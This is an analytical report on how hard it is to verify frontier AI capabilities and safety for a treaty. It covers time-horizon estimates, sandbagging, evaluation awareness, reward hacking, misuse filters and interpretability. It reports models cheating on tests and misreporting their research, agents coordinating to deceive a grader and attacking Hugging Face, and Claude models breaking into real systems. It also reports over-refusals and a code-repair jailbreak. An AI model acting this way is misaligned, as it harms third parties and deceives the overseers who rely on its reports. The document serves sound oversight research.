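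METR had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. In May, METR added a warning to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

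Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than individual scores. A METR researcher, replying to a critic under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, conceded that Opus 4.6 was beyond what the task suite could measure accurately, but said that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Since every model faces the same tasks, the differences between models are generally significant. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident that one model is more capable than another and still have little idea how far either is from a fixed limit.

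In June 2026 cheating added to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts, and the horizon depended almost entirely on the decision:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
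|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The top of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

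METR published a new test suite in November, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on the judgement tasks. When they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

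At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a test suite adequate for today's models with a 40-hour horizon will need tasks of about 400 hours by the end of 2027. Lee reports that METR pays the programmers it times at least $50 an hour. One attempt at a 400-hour task would therefore cost at least $20,000 and take ten weeks of full-time work, if METR could find an experienced programmer willing to do it. Evaluators can instead ask experts to estimate the times, which costs less, but then part of the measurement is a guess.

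### How hard the testers try

A test measures the model together with its scaffold, instructions and budget. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to perform at its best. METR begins each evaluation by trying several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixing needless failures. It then makes about 1,000 attempts on the main suite, looks for cheating and checks whether the model ran out of tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

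Poor elicitation can hide much of a model's ability. On one of the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. When testers let the model keep its reasoning and condensed the older material instead of deleting it, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model's weights, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). The model also produced a sixth as many tokens.

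Giving a model more computing power during a test can also raise its score. According to flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in June 2026 that results in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity varied with the inference budget. A tester with a small budget will therefore tend to underestimate what a well-funded company or state could do with the same model. No budget is large enough to guarantee that a test has found everything a model can do, and someone may find a better scaffold a month later. An inspector could correctly certify in March that a model is below the limit, and the same weights could exceed it by June.

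A developer's own safeguards can also interfere with testing. When outsiders ran Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35% of them, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. It had classed science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over in the middle of the task. The testers had to report separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. Testers can learn little from such refusals about what the model could do for its own developer or for someone who had removed the safeguards. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR a second version, which it called "railfree", and access to the model's unedited reasoning. Without that kind of cooperation, outside testers can measure only how the model performs with its safeguards on, and have to guess what it could do without them.

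### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues made an early measurement of it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. The score was the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for testing because the most worrying abilities are those of agents.

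The experiment was limited because the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that answers correctly when asked may not think about the question otherwise. Newer models do seem to think about it unprompted. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. R&D World reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with the model, acknowledges that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and made up research results. The cheating also hints at awareness, since a model that looks for hidden tests has presumably worked out that its answer will be graded.

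A model's ability to recognise tests matters if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never exceeds its permissions in those, but exceeds them in 5% of real jobs and 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Testers will see violations in 1% of their trials. If the next version recognises 96% of tests and is otherwise identical, they will see violations in 0.2%. The developer could report a fivefold improvement in safety, even though the violation rate in real jobs would still be 5%.

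METR found some comfort in how openly Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI could catch and report these faults, it would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI shared, a model had already tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR thinks traditional tests before release cannot rule out that training is teaching models to evade monitoring, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

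A model that knows it is being tested could also look worse than it is. The UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that all the attacks were simulated. The result is alarming if Astra didn't recognise the simulation, but if it did, it might have treated the attacks as harmless.

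### Underperforming on purpose

A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so to avoid restrictions or retraining, or because its developer trained it to. METR judged in 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, but METR's *Progress Report* (2025) warned that providing similar assurance for much more capable models would take considerable work.

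Sandbagging can be hard to detect. When one task can move an estimate from about 14 hours to 8, a model near the top of the suite could substantially lower its measured horizon by deliberately failing only one or two long tasks. Those failures would look like ordinary ones, so testers would probably need evidence from inside the model to show that they were deliberate.

### Testing whether AI can do AI research

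The most important ability for pacing is doing AI research without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this ability by Epoch AI, which publishes the capability index discussed earlier. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Each model had to invent a technique for use after pretraining that would beat a strong existing method. This meant coming up with ideas, writing the code, running the experiments and deciding what to try next.

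Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human result. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

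Both models wrote up their work as a success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. If a useless method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value. The models' transcripts show that they understood this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their techniques as more original than they were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of a model's research, which reduces the time the model saves.

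While the researchers were preparing their report, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result, even when the researchers gave it the paper. Models therefore seem to have trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

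The study is good evidence that these models could not easily replace a research team in mid-2026, but weaker evidence that they could not have done so at all, because it covers one invention, one budget and one way of running the agents. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports this with two more cases, in which agents worked on unpublished research questions and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. But such tests are hard to repeat, because new models learn a discovery in training once it is public. The evaluator then has to find another that is recent, important and missing from their training data.

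### What tests still reveal

Tests still change release decisions. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking with the user.

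OpenAI had made progress in reducing what it calls model laziness, a tendency to stop when a task gets difficult. A model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle is more useful but also more likely to bypass a restriction, and Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the right balance is hard to find. A test that measured only completed tasks would have rated the new model as an improvement.

The problems with testing do not weaken this result much, because OpenAI was looking for misconduct and found it. Observed misconduct is strong evidence, whatever the model may have hidden elsewhere. But OpenAI dropped only the release and planned to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI also designed the tests, ran them and set the passing standard. Outsiders could see that it dropped the release, but they could not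 have known if it had released the model despite the same evidence.

Testers can also recover information by making tests more like real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

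Records of actual use are more realistic still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. On these figures, OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks of around three hours. In METR's latest results, the equivalent task length is a working week, more than ten times as long. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such gaps prove the charts badly mislead people about what AI can do.

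Part of the gap may arise because the two measures are based on different people's time. METR times contractors who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their code well, a tenfold gap is about what one would expect, and both measures could be right. Naam's argument about the rate of improvement is stronger, because using different people's time would not by itself explain why the horizon grows more slowly in real use.

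Monitoring models during real work also partly avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. Mint reports that in September a monitoring system alerted OpenAI within 15 minutes that an agent in training, which should have been offline, had reached a public chatbot. The company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. But monitoring provides evidence only once a model is running, which is too late for a rule against building it.

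### A treaty limit set by a test score

Suppose a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under METR's standard method, which estimates its time horizon at 11.3 hours. If inspectors discarded the attempts in which it cheated, the estimate would rise to 71 hours and the model would be illegal. The treaty would therefore need a rule for scoring cheating, and each possible rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as success could ban a model for being good at finding faults in tests. Counting it as failure would reward a developer whose model cheats on long tasks, because every detected cheat would lower the model's score.

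Uncertain measurements would cause problems even if every party were honest. If inspectors used the best estimate, many models that were actually above the limit would pass. If they used the top of the confidence interval, they would have banned Claude Opus 4.6, whose upper bound was 66 hours, even though its best estimate was less than a third of the limit. A government that believed its model was safe would be very unlikely to accept the stricter rule, and its rivals would have good reason to distrust the looser one.

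A party near the limit would want its model to score low, just as it would when negotiating which tests go into a capability index. It could recommend a poor scaffold, insist on a small token budget in the name of fairness, or add safeguards that refuse difficult tasks. It could also train the model to fail particular tests. The first three each have an innocent explanation, and even deliberate failure may be hard to prove. Safety scores could be distorted in a similar way, since a party would want its model to look safer than it was by behaving well whenever it recognised a test.

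The inspectors would have to elicit the model's abilities themselves. They would need a version of the model without safeguards, a budget comparable to the developer's, and permission to train the model further on the tested tasks, which can bring out abilities it has withheld. METR had some of this access to Sol, but under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR said that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

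An agreement could also impose restrictions as soon as a model scores above the limit, because a high score proves that the ability exists. A lower score would count only alongside other evidence, such as records of what the model does inside the company. Parties would then gain less from a low score, but they would have to allow inspection of far more than one model.

Inspectors would still have to hide their test questions, or the next model would learn the answers in training, while developers would want to keep control of their models and of the data that passes through them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on retaining data from the model's use, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions. These two American organisations had no treaty between them and could leave the test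 undone, but inspectors from a rival state would have to settle whose computers run the test before they could begin.

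## Imperfect filters on training tasks and on misuse

Much of the misconduct that tests reveal may begin with faulty training tasks. Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, and Amodei attributes them partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments, according to Infobae. Developers also filter how people use a finished model, to prevent its use for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both kinds of filter miss some cases, and the parties to an agreement that relied on either would need to know how many.

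### How a training environment can reward cheating

Reinforcement learning takes place in training environments, which are tasks with automatic graders. The developer supplies instructions and a workspace with files and tools, and runs the model on the task several times. The grader, which may be a simple program or another AI model, scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to favour what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average.

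Suppose the task is to repair a program that miscalculates dates. The grader awards 1 point if all ten tests pass and 0 otherwise, but the developer forgot to protect the test file. In seven of eight attempts, the model tries to repair the program and fails. In the eighth, it replaces the tests with ones that always pass. The average score is 0.125. The cheating attempt is 0.875 above the average and the honest ones are 0.125 below it, so the update makes the model more likely to tamper with tests and slightly less likely to attempt a repair. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high grade by exploiting a fault in the grader or task instead of doing what the developer intended.

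A task with no honest solution is worse, because the model can learn from it only by cheating. If all eight attempts are honest, they all score 0, so none is better than the average and the weights don't change. Even if the model cheats in only 1 in 1,000 attempts at first, it has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in the next 1,000, and each success makes cheating more frequent.

Some reward hacks look like good behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, during training in February 2026, gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The model also addressed notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, because it had learned to do so in training environments that mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version of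 the model and changed the environments.

### How developers screen the tasks

Anthropic noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack only late in training, and has been building tools to detect such behaviour since. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers (models that sort text into categories) into an automated review of every environment, before and during training. A person then had to decide what to do about each environment the review flagged. By spring 2026, Anthropic's teams were producing environments faster than this system could vet them.

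In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software that runs them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as reward hacks, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Human reviewers in the new review sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

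Even a good filter can miss many faulty environments. In a hypothetical case, a developer has 100,000 environments, of which 5,000 (5%) are faulty, and its filter catches 95% of the faulty ones and rejects no sound ones. That leaves 95,000 sound environments and 250 faulty ones, so one in 381 is faulty. An inspector sampling these at random would need about 1,140 careful checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. At two hours a check, that is more than a year of full-time work for one person.

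Finding a few faults would not tell the inspector much about the filter either. In 1,140 checks, the inspector should find about three faults if the filter catches 95% and about six if it catches 90%. But with the weaker filter, the inspector would still find three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance. The inspector also doesn't know how many faulty environments there were originally. The 250 that remain could come from a filter that caught 95% of 5,000 or one that caught only half of 500.

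Reviewers dismiss some correct warnings because many others are false alarms. Suppose the same invented developer's automated review flags 97% of the faulty environments and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. People then have to examine 9,600 flags, about half of which are false alarms. If they wrongly dismiss one in ten of the correct flags, 635 faulty environments stay in training, compared with 150 if they make no mistakes. A more sensitive review would flag more of the faults but also give reviewers more false alarms to dismiss.

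### From cheating in training to wider misconduct

Researchers worry more that a model that learns to tamper with tests will become generally willing to break rules than that it will become a worse programmer. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of this in 2025. They trained a model on documents about reward hacking and then on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Once the model had learned to cheat in those environments, it did worse on all their tests of misalignment, which included sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. They could remove the problem by preventing the cheating, by making the safety training more varied, or by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those environments.

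The documents had prepared the model to cheat, so the experiment was fairly different from ordinary training. The effect also seems to depend on the set-up. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports only partial success in reproducing it with open models.

In a 2026 experiment closer to its normal practice, Anthropic trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real environments that its researchers knew to be hackable. They then tested the model in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents, with another AI model producing the response to each action. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked simulated systems, both internal and belonging to other companies. It would also tamper with its own reward, and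 would give advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorised cyberattack, and none of the public Claude models that Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree.

The experiment is good evidence that a large amount of reward hacking can cause serious misconduct. It is weaker evidence about a filter that works fairly well, because all 80 of its environments were hackable, whereas only one in 381 is faulty in the invented case. The model also appeared aligned when a situation had no obvious grader, so it could easily have passed an ordinary safety test.

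### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's July incident arose from a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and prove it by retrieving a secret string called the flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed independent account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

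The agents were supposed to work alone. Some, usually ones with impossible tasks, searched a shared store of software packages for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents there. One agent turned the store into a message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate any flag without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to deceive the grader. Some deliberately put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others.

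About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat, and the flags they already had would have earned full marks.

METR established a good deal about why the test led to cheating. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into through the specified weakness, so an agent given one of these targets cannot score honestly. The search for old versions of the software led agents to the package store, and through it to each other. The impossible targets gave agents a reason to cheat, but they don't explain why the agents were willing to act on it. That willingness presumably came from their training, which OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave out of the investigation. One OpenAI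 researcher mentioned that agents had sometimes been rewarded for working together, which could explain their cooperation, but METR did not examine that either.

METR's evidence also has gaps. Agents had disguised actions as different ones in at least 96 of the records. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, to read so much material, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. METR had neither seen nor checked those findings.

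In *AI #178*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI presented the incident largely as a problem of weak sandboxes and supervision. He blames training methods that reward a model for completing tasks by any means, and thinks the resulting misalignment will get worse by default. Anthropic's experiment with 80 environments makes his explanation more plausible, but confirming it would require examining how OpenAI trained these agents.

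### The incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic has found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. A partner had built all the exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although Claude was told in its instructions that it had no access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

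Anthropic's explanation of the incidents has changed. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it saw was a simulation. It also told Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later withdrew that statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In a longer assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

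The investigators also found no single root cause for this biased reasoning. The reasoning appeared in some training records but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Adding environments designed to teach good behaviour made it rarer.

The evidence for Amodei's attribution to broken environments is therefore weaker than his wording suggests. In August Anthropic called the link a hypothesis and said that cheating in training was not the only cause. The 80-environment experiment supports the link for recklessness, since a model rewarded for cheating became willing to do harm to finish a task. For biased reasoning, the training records are weak evidence against it. The investigators did establish that the models ran without their usual safeguards, with an open connection and no statement of which systems they were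 allowed to attack. They also established that Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe.

In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic credits better training environments for part of the improvement but is cautious about the figures, because the newer models always stated first, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

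### Filters on misuse

A misuse filter runs while people use the model. Its classifiers estimate how likely each request and answer is to involve something prohibited, such as writing malware, and the filter blocks the exchange if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The developer can lower the threshold to catch more misuse, but the filter will also block more legitimate work.

Because malicious requests are rare, catching a few more of them can mean blocking many more harmless ones. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are attempts to build a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop 95 dangerous conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones. If a lower threshold raises the catch rate to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 3%, the filter will stop four more dangerous conversations and about 250,000 more harmless ones. These numbers are invented,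 but the refusals that spoiled Claude Fable 5's results on Agents' Last Exam show that real false alarms can be common.

Computer security is especially hard to filter because defenders and attackers need the same knowledge. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after learning of a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz explains in *AI #173* that the jailbreak was a request to fix a piece of code. Fable refused to hack a server, but it would find and repair a program's weaknesses, and a user could work backwards from the repair to an attack. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could not block this without removing much of the model's ability to program. His argument seems right for requests like that one, though it applies less to biology, where few legitimate users need instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous.

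A filter also has to be running, because even an accurate one catches nothing while it is off. Anthropic's August risk report showed that the company had left its biological-weapons classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). In the security exercises, Anthropic deliberately switched off the cyber filters so that testers could measure the models' full abilities. It later found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

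In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. A filter that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. The hypothetical filter above misses five dangerous conversations out of 100 whichever model it protects. Those five may do no harm if the model can tell an amateur little more than a search engine could, but even one may be too many if the model can guide the amateur through an attack on a power grid. Models may be close to that level of ability, since OpenAI has determined that its Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability.

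The pause probably costs Anthropic sales, which makes it a more convincing signal than a promise. But companies also have a commercial reason to appear cautious. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to seem more attuned to safety concerns, without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable model. To judge whether Anthropic had good reasons to end its pause, a rival would need to see how many attacks the improved filters miss and what miss rate Anthropic was aiming for. Like any delay before release, the pause does not by itself slow Anthropic's internal work.

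### What an inspector could confirm

An inspector could test a misuse filter without the developer's help by opening ordinary accounts and sending prohibited requests. If the filter blocked all of 1,000 varied requests, the inspector could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 0.3% of requests like those. But attackers try many wordings until one works and then reuse it, so a filter with a tiny average miss rate can still fail completely against them.

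Testing from outside would not have revealed the gap in the contractors' conversations, because contractors did not use the model through the public product. To find it, the inspector would have needed a list of every way people reach the model, with records showing which filters ran on each. A developer could also relax the threshold the day after a successful inspection. Repeated tests from accounts that the developer cannot recognise would make this risky, and they would cost little.

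The filter on training environments is much harder to check, because it leaves no trace in a public product. An inspector could plant known faults instead of searching for the ones that remain. If the inspector added 200 faulty environments and the filter caught 190, its catch rate for faults of that kind would be between about 91% and 97%. This test takes far less work than 1,140 careful checks and measures the filter directly. But it covers only the kinds of faults that the inspector can think of, and a developer that recognised the planted environments could give them special attention.

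The inspector could also examine the finished model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure whether a model behaves well for the wrong reasons. The method trains the model further to give it contrasting beliefs about what earns a reward, then compares how it behaves under each. If its conduct changes to match those beliefs, its earlier good conduct may have been a way to score well. This test could catch the effects of faults that the filters missed, but the inspector would need permission to train the model.

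A developer's own count of reward hacks is less reliable evidence. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against the cheating monitors observe may push a model towards cheating they are less likely to notice. If monitors detect 90% of crude cheats and 10% of subtle ones, and training turns 100 crude attempts into subtle ones, alerts fall from 90 to 10 even though the model cheats as often as before.

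Full access to the records does not solve this. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records for break-ins and missed one incident because it had overlooked a set of exercises that also had internet access. It then scanned 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This time it found all four incidents and nothing else as severe. But when the company tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they failed to flag the Mythos 5 attack because they, too, accepted the model's insistent claim that it was in a simulation. If a company can miss such a case in its own records, a foreign inspector with a few weeks and a sample of those records could easily miss one too.

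### Whether careful operation is enough

Amodei believes the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". These choices include how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can examine the model's internals, and whether it holds the model back when something seems wrong. Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment. He agrees that mistakes can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he finds no explanation of why Amodei expects the same approach to work for much more powerful ones, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it didn't.

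Anthropic's record gives Amodei some support. The company noticed Mythos Preview's unwanted behavior within days and reversed it, and during the month-long freeze it found faults in a tenth of its environments. Its public models did not behave like the one it had deliberately trained on hackable tasks. Several of the failures were ordinary lapses that more careful work can prevent, such as an open internet connection or classifiers that nobody had switched on.

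However, careful work has to improve quickly just to keep up. If the developer in the invented case doubles its environments to 200,000 and 5% are still faulty, its filter must catch 97.5% of the faults instead of 95% to leave the same 250. AI can help with the screening, but it also helps to produce the environments, and more capable models will find cheats that people and older models do not recognise. Anthropic says that monitoring and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance. Amodei could reply that this is why he wants to slow down. That reply works if more time and effort will fix the faults. Mowshowitz doubts that they will, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to fix the underlying problem, which is that training produces models driven to complete tasks whatever their users intended.

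The evidence so far favours Amodei's view for today's models but does not settle the question for much stronger ones. If Amodei is right that operational care is enough, an agreement could require developers to screen every environment, keep their filters running and fix what they find, and inspectors could check much of that from records and planted faults. If Mowshowitz is right, a developer could pass all those inspections and still train a dangerous model, so the agreement would also have to keep developers from building more capable models until someone found a better way to align them.

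## What interpretability can and cannot confirm

A developer could screen its training tasks well, keep its filters running and still produce a model that behaves well only when its inputs suggest it will be graded. Interpretability research might let an inspector identify such a model's goals by examining its internals.

### Why behaviour can mislead

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), compares testing a model for deceit with asking people whether they are terrorists. How they answer may be informative, but the method is unreliable. Evaluation awareness makes it less reliable still, because a model that recognises a test can give the answers the testers hope for.

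Internal evidence could help with two questions that tests leave open. The first is whether a model that fails a task near a capability limit lacks the ability or is holding back. If inspectors found the correct answer represented inside the model while it wrote a wrong one, they would have good reason to think it was holding back. The second is whether a model that behaves well in a safety test would do the same outside it. The good result would count for much less if the model's internal activity showed that it was tracking what the grader could see.

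Anyone who has a model's weights can easily record every number the model computes while producing an answer. But there are billions of these numbers, and no engineer decided what any of them would represent.

### Probes, features and circuits

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the lists mean.

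The simplest tool is a probe, which measures one property. Researchers run the model on examples that have the property, record the activations and find the direction those activations share. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* uses a hypothetical model with three neurons, whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] on text about cats. These averages give the cat direction. To score a new passage, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching average, add the results and divide by the length of the cat direction, 0.87. Activations of [0.7, 0.2, 0.3] score 0.76 and activations of [0, 0.9, 0.1] score 0.04, so only the first passage is likely to be about cats.

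A probe for deception works in the same way. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) built such probes for an open model and set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would trigger it. The probes then caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests, but the researchers still thought this insufficient as a robust defence. A probe also scores only one property, which someone had to think of in advance and illustrate with examples, and it leaves the rest of the model's computation unexplained.

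Researchers use learned features to try to find the properties without knowing them in advance. They first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated ones. Models seem to store concepts in combinations of neurons. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, but 1,000 neurons form 499,500, so a model can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. The combinations are also ambiguous, since all three neurons firing could mean the text is about a cat on a chair or a cat eating bread.

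Researchers separate the combinations by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a few entries in a very large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and the autoencoder produces a short list of active features and their strengths for each token. Researchers, or other AI models they use, label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature Anthropic found corresponds to "genres of music that express discontent". Researchers can also strengthen a feature to see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

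Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the company had found perhaps 3%. The features it did find may also be less clear than their labels suggest. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text or to text with no logical connection to God. In practical work such as lie detection, feature maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

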